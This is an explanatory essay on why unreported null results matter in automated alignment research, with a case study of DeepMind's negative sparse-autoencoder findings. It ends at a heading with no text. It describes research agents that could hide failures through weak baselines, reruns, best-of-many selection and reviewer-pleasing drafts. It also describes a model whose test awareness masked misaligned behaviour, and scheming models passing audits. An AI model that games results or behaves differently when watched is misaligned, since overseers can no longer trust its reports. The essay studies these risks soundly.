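# Why null results matter in automated alignment research, and how they compare with research speed

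## What a null result is and how AI agents do alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Until recently people did all of it, but research agents now do part of it. These are AI systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results with little human help. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes giving such agents a growing share of the research as a leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than people. The proposal is attractive because agents work in parallel and cost little, which speeds up research.

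A null result is a finding that a method does not beat its comparison, or that an effect researchers looked for did not appear. Experiments often produce null results, but few are published. Published ones spare later researchers from repeating failed experiments. In alignment, they have sometimes led people to leave a favoured line of work, such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. If agents run the experiments and their failures go unreported, faster research may leave the field knowing less about what does not work. Researchers disagree about how large that loss is and whether speed can make up for it, partly because they have different null results in mind.

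### Three findings under one name

A null result is one where the data do not justify rejecting the null hypothesis, which is usually the assumption that a treatment has no effect. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to machine learning, where the usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. The simple or standard method used for comparison is called the baseline. The choice of baseline matters because almost any method can beat a poor enough one.

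A null result can arise in different ways. Let *d* be the new method's score minus the baseline's, and let *m* be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which the researcher fixes before the experiment. The experiment gives an estimate of *d* and a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values consistent with the data. If the whole interval is below zero, the method did worse than the baseline. If the interval contains zero and stays between −*m* and +*m*, the experiment was precise enough to rule out a difference that matters. If it contains zero but extends past +*m*, the experiment was too small to tell whether the method is a meaningful improvement.

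*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives an example of a test that was too small to be conclusive. Its effect was non-significant, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.35. If effects of 0.2 or more matter, these data don't settle whether the effect is that large. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

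A plain significance test gives the result "not significant" both when it precisely finds no difference and when it had little chance of detecting one. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes several large replication projects that confused these two cases by counting a non-significant original result and a non-significant repeat as a successful replication. Studies with small enough samples will nearly always meet that standard. The comparison with the margin *m* is the idea behind equivalence testing, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends to researchers who need to show that a difference is too small to matter.

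Null results in machine learning are also ambiguous because a sound idea can fail through bad tuning or a bug. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took a training idea that agents had found on small models and tried it on one of Anthropic's production models. Their best configuration gained half a point on held-out data, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The null result therefore doesn't establish whether the idea fails at scale.

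*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes three labels for failed experiments: the experiment was flawed, it was sound and the answer was no, or nobody can tell which. The scheme is preliminary and Lee has not tested it. It implies that a usable report of a failure must include the sample size, the baseline and the tuning effort, because readers cannot classify the null result without them. Lee also concedes that a large number of unsorted failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

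### Failed methods and absent dangers

Null results in alignment can be good news or bad. A *method null* is the finding that a safety method does not work. For example, a training procedure meant to stop a model from flattering its users might not reduce the flattery, or a detector of deceptive answers might do no better than a simple classifier. A *danger null* is the finding that a danger researchers looked for did not appear. For example, auditors might put a model through hundreds of staged scenarios in which lying would benefit it and never see it lie. The statistics are much the same in both cases, but a method null disappoints the people who proposed the method, while a danger null pleases those who want to release the model. Drug trials produce the same two kinds of null result, since finding no benefit keeps a drug off the market and finding no side effects helps its developer sell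 it.

If a research pipeline rewarded good news, perhaps because its designers score agents on improvement or because the company running it wants to release the model, method nulls would tend to be left out of its output, while danger nulls would go into the summaries and release documents. Readers would then see only safety methods that worked and dangers that nobody found, and both would make the model look safer than it is. Publishing more null results in general would help with method nulls, but it could make the problem with danger nulls worse if the added results came from tests too small to find anything.

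Danger nulls also give less direct evidence about what people want to know. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very advanced system, because nobody can safely put it where it could do serious harm and watch. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty evaluations or probes of internal activity. Even a large and careful danger null is therefore a result about the proxy, and researchers still have to judge how far it carries over to the system's alignment.

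### Publication bias and the file drawer

Publication bias exists when the direction or statistical significance of a finding influences whether it is published. The "file drawer" is an older metaphor for part of this bias, which the literature traces to a 1979 paper by Robert Rosenthal. It refers to studies that found null results and were never published. These studies are hard to count because outsiders don't see them.

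In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what became of 221 experiments run from 2002 to 2012 by Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences. This programme, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, and their designs must pass review and have adequate statistical power, so the experiments are of comparable quality. The archive lists every experiment that ran, whatever the result, so Franco and colleagues could include those that were never published. Where they found no paper, they wrote to the researchers.

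| Result, by the authors' own account | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |

The gap arose mainly because researchers didn't write up their null results, not because journals rejected them. Among experiments that were written up, 10 of 17 null results (59%) and 56 of 87 strong results (64%) were published, and Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between results and publication at that stage. Of 26 researchers who explained in some detail why they had written nothing, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using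 smaller convenience samples.

These were social scientists running surveys. Machine learning has no comparable archive, so the evidence there is indirect. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 76 claimed to beat a standard numerical method and four reported falling short. Good methods could explain that ratio, but the review also found papers that gave running times for some equations and left out others, or that compared against a strong baseline in the main text and a weaker one in the abstract. Lee, citing the same review, reports that 79% of the winning claims relied on weak baselines. A weak baseline can evidently make a null result look like a win.

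Karl and colleagues add that unreported null results lead to duplicated work. Two groups that independently succeed with the same idea produce two similar papers, but if the idea fails and nobody reports it, group after group may use its computing budget to learn that it doesn't work.

### How an automated pipeline works, and where failures drop out

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 24 working systems that automate some or all of the research cycle. In 21 of them, a person is still involved at some point, often to set the topic. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of benchmark creation, found that human researchers still played a pivotal part, especially at the idea stage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the clearest example in alignment, an Anthropic system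 in which teams of five agents train faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) out of small models.

In this system, the cycle begins when four "librarian" agents compile a shared survey of earlier methods. The survey omits failures that human researchers never published, so these are missing before the agents run any experiments. The language model behind the agents may have the same gap. Lee argues that a model trained on literature that mostly reports positive results will overestimate the odds of success, and proposes testing this against the known outcomes of clinical trials, but has no data yet. There is stronger evidence that the literature influences what agents try. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% used one recipe, which builds on a published one. For power seeking, 95% belonged to a single family.

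Each agent then ranks a few candidate methods and proposes one. The baseline and the measure of success have to be set at this point, and an agent that chooses both can make a failed method look like a success by picking a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues set the benchmarks themselves. They also make each agent describe its method in a short paper without results, which the system freezes before any scores come in, so the agent cannot revise its description afterwards. However, the scores measure improvement over the untrained model, so they don't by themselves show whether a new method beats an established one.

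The agent then runs the experiment. Code crashes, training diverges, and first configurations often do badly. When a result is poor, the agent must decide whether to treat it as a bug or as a finding. If it keeps adjusting and rerunning until the result improves, the earlier runs go unrecorded unless another program logs them. Only nine of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' survey come with the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider reconstruct the runs.

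The pipeline then selects which results to report. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score they report for a fault is the best of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through independent, normally distributed noise, the best score would be on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. A reader who sees only the best score cannot correct for this bias. Developers of 16 of the 24 surveyed systems disclose how they selected results. Ding and colleagues list undisclosed selection as a plausible risk but do not claim to have documented it.

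The social scientists lost most of their null results at the writing stage, because of career concerns and limited time. An agent has no career and could write up every failure for very little money. Whether it does depends on its instructions and what its training rewarded. It can also present a failure as something else by leading with whichever measure happened to come out well.

In many systems another language model reviews the draft. Ding and colleagues warn that when a pipeline keeps the drafts its own reviewer scores highly, the writer ends up optimizing for the reviewer's biases. They cite audits in which automated reviewers marked down critical or risk-flagging statements. A candid null result would probably score badly too, though this is inferred from these audits rather than measured. Human venues are also exposed to AI reviewing. Lee quotes a Pangram Labs count that flagged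 21% of the 75,800 reviews at a large 2026 machine-learning conference as entirely AI-generated.

Each round of research builds on the records kept from earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues' agents start every round in a fresh session, with a memory file of what they have tried and how it scored. They also read a forum and a leaderboard where each agent posts its results and code, so failed methods that reach the scoring stage stay visible to the other agents during the run. If a pipeline passed on only the winning paper, agents in the next round would have to rediscover the failures.

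The record is everything later readers can find out about which experiments took place and how they ended. A null result can be lost in running, selecting, writing, reviewing or handing on, and small losses at each step compound. If each step preserved 90% of null results, 59% would reach the record; at 70%, 17% would. These percentages are illustrations, and the true ones may differ widely between pipelines.

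### Who reads the output

Other agents read the record to decide what to try, and a null result helps them mainly by ruling something out. The people who allocate staff and compute need null results to work out how often a research direction succeeds. If they see only the successes, a direction with one success in two attempts looks the same as one with one success in fifty. Bowkis and colleagues expect humans in later stages of automation to act much like a funding body judging the output of a grant, and they list steering a body of research among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed. Null results also matter to governments, though less directly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that policymakers already have an incomplete picture of what AI cannot do because few negative results are published.

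People who write safety assessments depend on the record most heavily. Bowkis and colleagues treat the final product of an automated alignment programme as an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), given the evidence. That estimate goes wrong if the people making it do not know how the evidence was selected. In a toy case, an aligned model passes every audit, and a scheming one passes each audit independently with probability one half. If five audits are run and all are passed, the results favour alignment by 32 to 1. But if the pipeline ran ten audits and forwarded only five passes, a scheming model would have passed at least five 62% of the time, so the same five reports favour alignment by only 1.6 to 1.

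Method nulls also enter the assessment, because whoever writes it needs to know how often a monitor or training fix they rely on has failed elsewhere. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues outline, a good enough assessment clears the new agent for deployment, and that agent then helps assess its successor. The next assessment therefore uses a record with any gaps left by the previous one.

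## How negative results on sparse autoencoders changed interpretability research

A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then a popular tool for looking inside language models. In March 2025 the team reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical safety task, and that it would put less effort into them. Human researchers ran these experiments and wrote down their reasons for the decision, so outsiders can see which null results changed their plans and which would not have done so alone.

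### What sparse autoencoders and linear probes do

For each token of text (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single position in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than the vector has positions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

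An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions without labelled examples. Its encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, the latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder stores one direction *d* for each latent and rebuilds an approximation of *x* by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant *b*:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

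Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small on average:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term grows with the total activity of the latents, so it pushes most of them to zero. Some designs instead fix how many latents may be active. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a small Google model whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. Their SAEs had 73,728 latents, with between 80 and 320 active on a typical token. To label a latent, people or another language model read the passages that activate it most strongly. Early SAEs had latents for DNA sequences and for legal terminology.

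A linear probe is far simpler than an SAE. A researcher collects examples that have some property and examples that lack it, records the model's activations on both, and fits one weight for each position in the activation vector so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present. Training a probe takes very little compute, but unlike with an SAE, the researcher has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

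High hopes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were much of why the field put so much work into them. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks preserved, Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, described those initial hopes as very ambitious. The hope was that SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply and ideally break down a model's activations completely. With a complete list of a model's concepts, researchers might notice signs of deception without first having examples of deception to train on. Groups soon scaled SAEs up from toy models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and published many new designs. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, called SAEs the field's biggest bet, but one that hadn't lived up to initial expectations.

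Progress on SAEs was hard to measure because nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model. Researchers mostly compared designs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Lower reconstruction error is better, but this comparison doesn't show how low the error must be for an SAE to be useful.

### Detecting harmful requests behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

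Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as catching deceptive models, they should already make something new possible. So they looked for a downstream task, meaning a practical task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with well-built baselines on it. They would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the baseline while working in a different way.

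The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) made the model comply. The team picked this task partly because it expected SAEs to have an advantage. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones such as formatting. The team thought a probe limited to a handful of SAE latents would have to rely on central concepts such as danger or violence, and so would work better when the prompts changed.

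The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set 1,014. Harmful requests came from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team also built an out-of-distribution set of 3,850 examples that deliberately differed from the training data. It drew on other collections, including prompts that look toxic but aren't, and used two jailbreaks that were absent from training. The team also turned harmful text into harmless prompts. In training, for example, the model might have to count the words in a dangerous request, while in the out-of-distribution set it had to repeat one in capitals. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder.

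All the probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The team scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts (out of distribution). A probe that used only the single best SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

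Before accepting this result, the researchers checked whether the problem lay in their own SAEs. They had trained the originals on ordinary text, which might have lacked concepts specific to conversations. They tried retraining SAEs from scratch on chats, finetuning existing ones, and reinitialising some of the latents to let them learn something new. These versions all performed about equally well, and finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with finetuned ones. The SAEs were therefore discarding information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

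The test covered only one concept, at one layer of one model. The baseline was also so good that SAEs had almost no room to beat it, so the experiment could count against them much more easily than in their favour. The baseline's strength doesn't explain why the SAEs did worse, though, since they could have matched it.

The cause of the failure is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them poorly. Accidental patterns in the data may also have their own latents, so making a probe sparse would not necessarily favor the real signal. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true, but said it was extremely hard to tell which problems better training could fix.

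SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked their data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison. The linear probe, which beat the SAEs, would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, so the cleaning probably improved its score.

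### Early gains that strong baselines removed

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had asked a similar question on a much larger scale. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and tested probes on Gemma 2 9B, then replicated the core results on a Llama model. To imitate a practitioner choosing among tools, they tried five ordinary methods on each task, from logistic regression to small neural networks, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options, which should raise the test score if SAE probes are worth having.

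With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help only where ordinary probes struggle, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and corrupted up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average under any of these conditions, and they did worse on eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In one of these, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent whose label mentioned living rooms did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French prompts because it had learned only the English words.

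Some early results favoured SAEs, but further comparison with baselines weakened them. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a prompt instead of only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they replaced the baseline, which read only the last token, with one that could also use the whole prompt. SAEs also seemed useful for finding errors in data. One latent appeared to pick out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct, and a check with three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers later found that plain logistic regression could also spot the bad labels.

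If the researchers had stopped before improving the baselines, they could have reported several successes for SAEs. Reviewers found the same weak-baseline problem in machine learning for fluid flow, but here the people who got the promising results kept working until those results disappeared. That extra work is substantial and has little obvious reward.

Kantamneni and colleagues also remarked that, despite a large literature on SAEs, they knew of only two papers that had found SAEs unhelpful on a downstream task. One showed that SAE latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography, and the other that adjusting SAE latents removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than existing methods. They counted only three positive results, each a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality. Most SAE papers measured reconstruction, so negative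 results may have been rare because few researchers had tested SAEs on downstream tasks, rather than because they were hiding failures.

A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled experiments from 2023 which found that linear probes were very good at classification, and that a simple difference between average activations worked well for both classifying text and changing model behaviour. The results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, so anyone searching the literature for good baselines in the following year could have overlooked them. The commenter thought in hindsight that the results should have had more attention, although the experiments didn't include SAEs, which were only just appearing at the time.

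### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues described their own probing results as disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also gave weight to similar results from other groups. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAEs didn't help with other kinds of probing, Farrell and colleagues that they didn't help with unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), and Wu and colleagues that they didn't help with steering (changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its activations). A technique can fail at one task and be good at others, so one failure is weak evidence about the rest. But the team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks where they beat baselines.

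The team also considered the successes of SAEs, but most of those with a clear baseline seemed niche or contrived. One example was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily. Nanda gave the same reasons in the exchange that Marks preserved, and also cited technical flaws found in SAEs, including missing concepts and latents that stayed inactive on text that should activate them. He said the harmful-intent experiment was not his only reason for such a drastic change. His team disagreed about how much that experiment should count.

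These four failures are not fully independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the unlearning paper. The work also shared models and SAEs. But several of these researchers had built the SAEs they were testing and had reason to want a different answer, which makes their negative results easier to believe.

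The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs but not to abandon them. It speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs, and planned to move to other topics, such as comparing models before and after further training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. In the same exchange, Conmy wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, and that since the initial experiments he had mostly worked on other uses of model internals and on evaluations.

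Smith and colleagues never turned this influential null result into a paper of its own. They introduced their post as a collection of findings that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. Most of the social scientists with null results in Franco and colleagues' study didn't write them up, but this team shared theirs on a forum, a less formal outlet. The forum's administrators then promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results.

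### Detection and discovery

Marks thought the experiment was worth doing but disagreed about what it had tested. In his view, it tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. He argued that when a baseline that doesn't use interpretability wins, people should expect less of interpretability as a whole, at least for that task. He was also disappointed by the choice of task, because he saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with it.

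Another commenter argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept when researchers already have clean examples of it. SAE latents contain less information than the activations they come from, so a sparse probe is at a disadvantage. An SAE might also have learned the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's and might be more interesting to study, even if it gives a lower score. Nanda replied to Marks that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent. If SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, then it counts against them that linear probes work and SAEs don't, whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly worse than the baseline, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

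In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) respond to this disagreement with a general defence of SAEs. They argue that the negative results come from acting on concepts researchers already know, and the positive results from discovering concepts they don't. Probing, unlearning and steering all start with a known concept, for which researchers can usually collect examples, and SAEs tend to do worse than other methods on these tasks. SAEs are more promising for generating hypotheses about a model or dataset, where no labelled examples exist yet. The 2026 conference version of the paper proposes uses ranging from auditing AI models to social science research.

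The distinction fits the DeepMind experiment. The SAEs lost at detecting harmful intent, which the team had defined in advance, but they revealed the question marks, which nobody had been looking for. The distinction also makes the claim for SAEs much smaller than it was in 2023 and 2024, when many people hoped for a complete account of a model's concepts. It leaves open whether SAEs discover things better than methods that take less compute. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in their data by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages it scored highest. Marks reported that plain semantic search of the training data was a good baseline in a game where teams audited a model for a hidden goal. Discovery is harder to score than detection, so a null result on discovery would be harder to recognise, and SAEs could keep a reputation for discovery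 without good evidence for it.

### What the team did next

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a broader change of direction. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on problems that matter more directly for the safety of advanced AI. The paper recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. It also recommends testing ideas on what the team calls proxy tasks, which resemble downstream tasks but are clearly linked to a larger safety goal.

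The team used its own work on SAEs as a case study. It wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster by measuring SAEs on proxy tasks instead of reconstruction. In the first six months after the research that started the SAE boom, it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it wanted. It learned far more when SAEs failed at probing and unlearning. The team said it deprioritised SAE research because of these null results, since SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. It also said it would have struggled to reach this conclusion with any confidence without proxy tasks like these.

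Besides the null results, the DeepMind team attributed the broader change to more capable models, which now showed behaviour worth studying directly, and to slow progress on reverse-engineering in general. A later example seems to have strengthened the team's view. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the best such direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind researchers noted that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

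They kept SAEs for discovery. By December 2025 their position was close to that of Peng and colleagues. They considered SAEs a powerful tool for finding things nobody had anticipated, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person, but recommended building a dataset once there was something definite to study.

### Random baselines and an earlier warning

The negative results also led other researchers to examine how SAEs were evaluated. Korznikov and colleagues, who cite the failures on downstream tasks as part of their motivation, asked whether standard measures could distinguish an SAE that has learned meaningful concepts from one that has not. To find out, they built SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. They fixed the decoder's directions at random in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a looser version, which they call soft-frozen,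 the decoder's directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. If the standard measures reflect what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than these versions.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (accuracy of predictions from a latent's label) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
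| Sparse probing (accuracy) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing score measures how well a change to the latents alters one fact without affecting others. For example, a good edit would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak would still be French.

The random baselines differ in how much training they allow. The 0.79 for reconstruction comes from the soft-frozen version, in which each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a learned component of 0.6. With the decoder or the encoder completely fixed, reconstruction fell to about 0.6 and causal editing scores were also clearly lower, so training does improve both. Training mattered least for sparse probing, where an SAE with a fixed random decoder and a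 trained one both scored 0.70 with 225 active latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known concept directions, with about 20 mixed into each activation. In the more realistic setting, where some concepts are much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained around 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the concepts it is supposed to find. The researchers call this a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

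Saliency maps, an earlier interpretability tool, faced a similar test. They highlight the parts of an image that are supposed to explain a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some popular methods produced much the same map either way, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. People had found the maps convincing because they looked reasonable, much as readable latents made SAEs look successful. The comparison with SAEs is limited because the 2018 paper only tests methods, while the DeepMind case is informative because the research team also described how the findings changed its plans.

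### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Researchers still use SAEs and try to improve them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls them a core interpretability tool but finds that the standard benchmark suite is a poor guide to which SAEs are better. Scores on two of the suite's measures get worse as an SAE trains, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On several other measures, when the same set of closely related SAEs was trained from three different random starting points, a different one scored best each time. A researcher who ran such a comparison only once could report noise as an improvement, and others might then build on it.

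The most reliable measure that Chanin tested comes from the null result of Kantamneni and colleagues. It uses their method of fitting probes and their 113 datasets, compared with five datasets for the older probing measure in the suite. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, the scores varied by about 0.2%, while one of the faulty measures varied by 23%. But it struggled to distinguish SAEs of the same basic design. The suite also includes a test that grew out of the failed attempt to use SAEs for unlearning. Both failures gave later researchers a way to check whether SAEs had improved. An automated system that recorded only the scores of its failed experiments would lose this benefit, because the useful part was the data and code.

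One of the original failures may be partly fixable. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) revisits the comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which SAEs did badly at steering. With a different way of labelling latents, SAEs performed about as well as the study's LoRA baseline, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. The paper accepts that optimism about SAEs has faded and claims only that they can live up to the original hype to an extent. If the finding holds up, the earlier null result was partly due to the labels used to choose latents, and not only to the SAEs themselves. Work on SAE steering continues in papers such as *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026). The original comparison helped by giving later researchers a specific baseline to reach and a published setup in which to look for the fault.

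## The case that unreported failures do more harm than slow research

The DeepMind team could change course on sparse autoencoders because it could weigh failures reported by several groups. Without those reports it would probably have carried on, with little reason to suspect a mistake. Slow research does harm too, but people can usually see that harm, since they know which problems they haven't solved. This difference in visibility is the main argument for putting complete reporting ahead of speed.

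### An assessment that looks right and is wrong

The most developed argument for this view comes from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that an automated alignment programme could produce an overall safety assessment that is convincing and badly wrong, even if its agents aren't scheming. They set aside the possibilities that scheming agents sabotage the programme or that humans and agents together can't find a way to align the next system. People would know if they had failed to find a solution, but a convincing, wrong assessment would make them think they had succeeded, and they would deploy a misaligned system.

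The danger arises because alignment research includes many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task lacks the clear test of success that a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has. People may still judge a fuzzy task well, as when they decide whether a photograph contains a bus. It is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what experiments on proxies imply about the alignment of a much more capable system. Chen and colleagues cite this argument when they limit their claims. Their agents worked on faults that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

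Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes on these tasks to be harder to find than people's. Training agents on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make errors that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

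These shared errors do the most damage when someone adds up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, they may be wrong together. In the toy case of the audits, an aligned model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, so ten passes favour alignment by about 1,000 to 1 if the audits are independent. But suppose all ten use the same detector, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it doesn't work on this kind of model, in which case a scheming model always passes. Ten passes then favour alignment by only about 10 to 1.

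Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss null results directly, so the connection to them is an inference. In the toy case, the best evidence about how likely the detector is to fail would be an earlier experiment in which it missed deception by a model trained to deceive. If that null result raised the estimated chance of failure from one in ten to one in two, the ten passes would favour alignment by only 2 to 1. If agents ran the experiment but left it out of their reports, all ten papers could be accurate and the assessment would still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues call it an aggregation-level failure when correct outputs lead to a wrong conclusion because someone has misjudged how they are related.

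Allocating resources requires a similar inference, since someone has to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues think people are already bad at this, and that unreported failures make it harder.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

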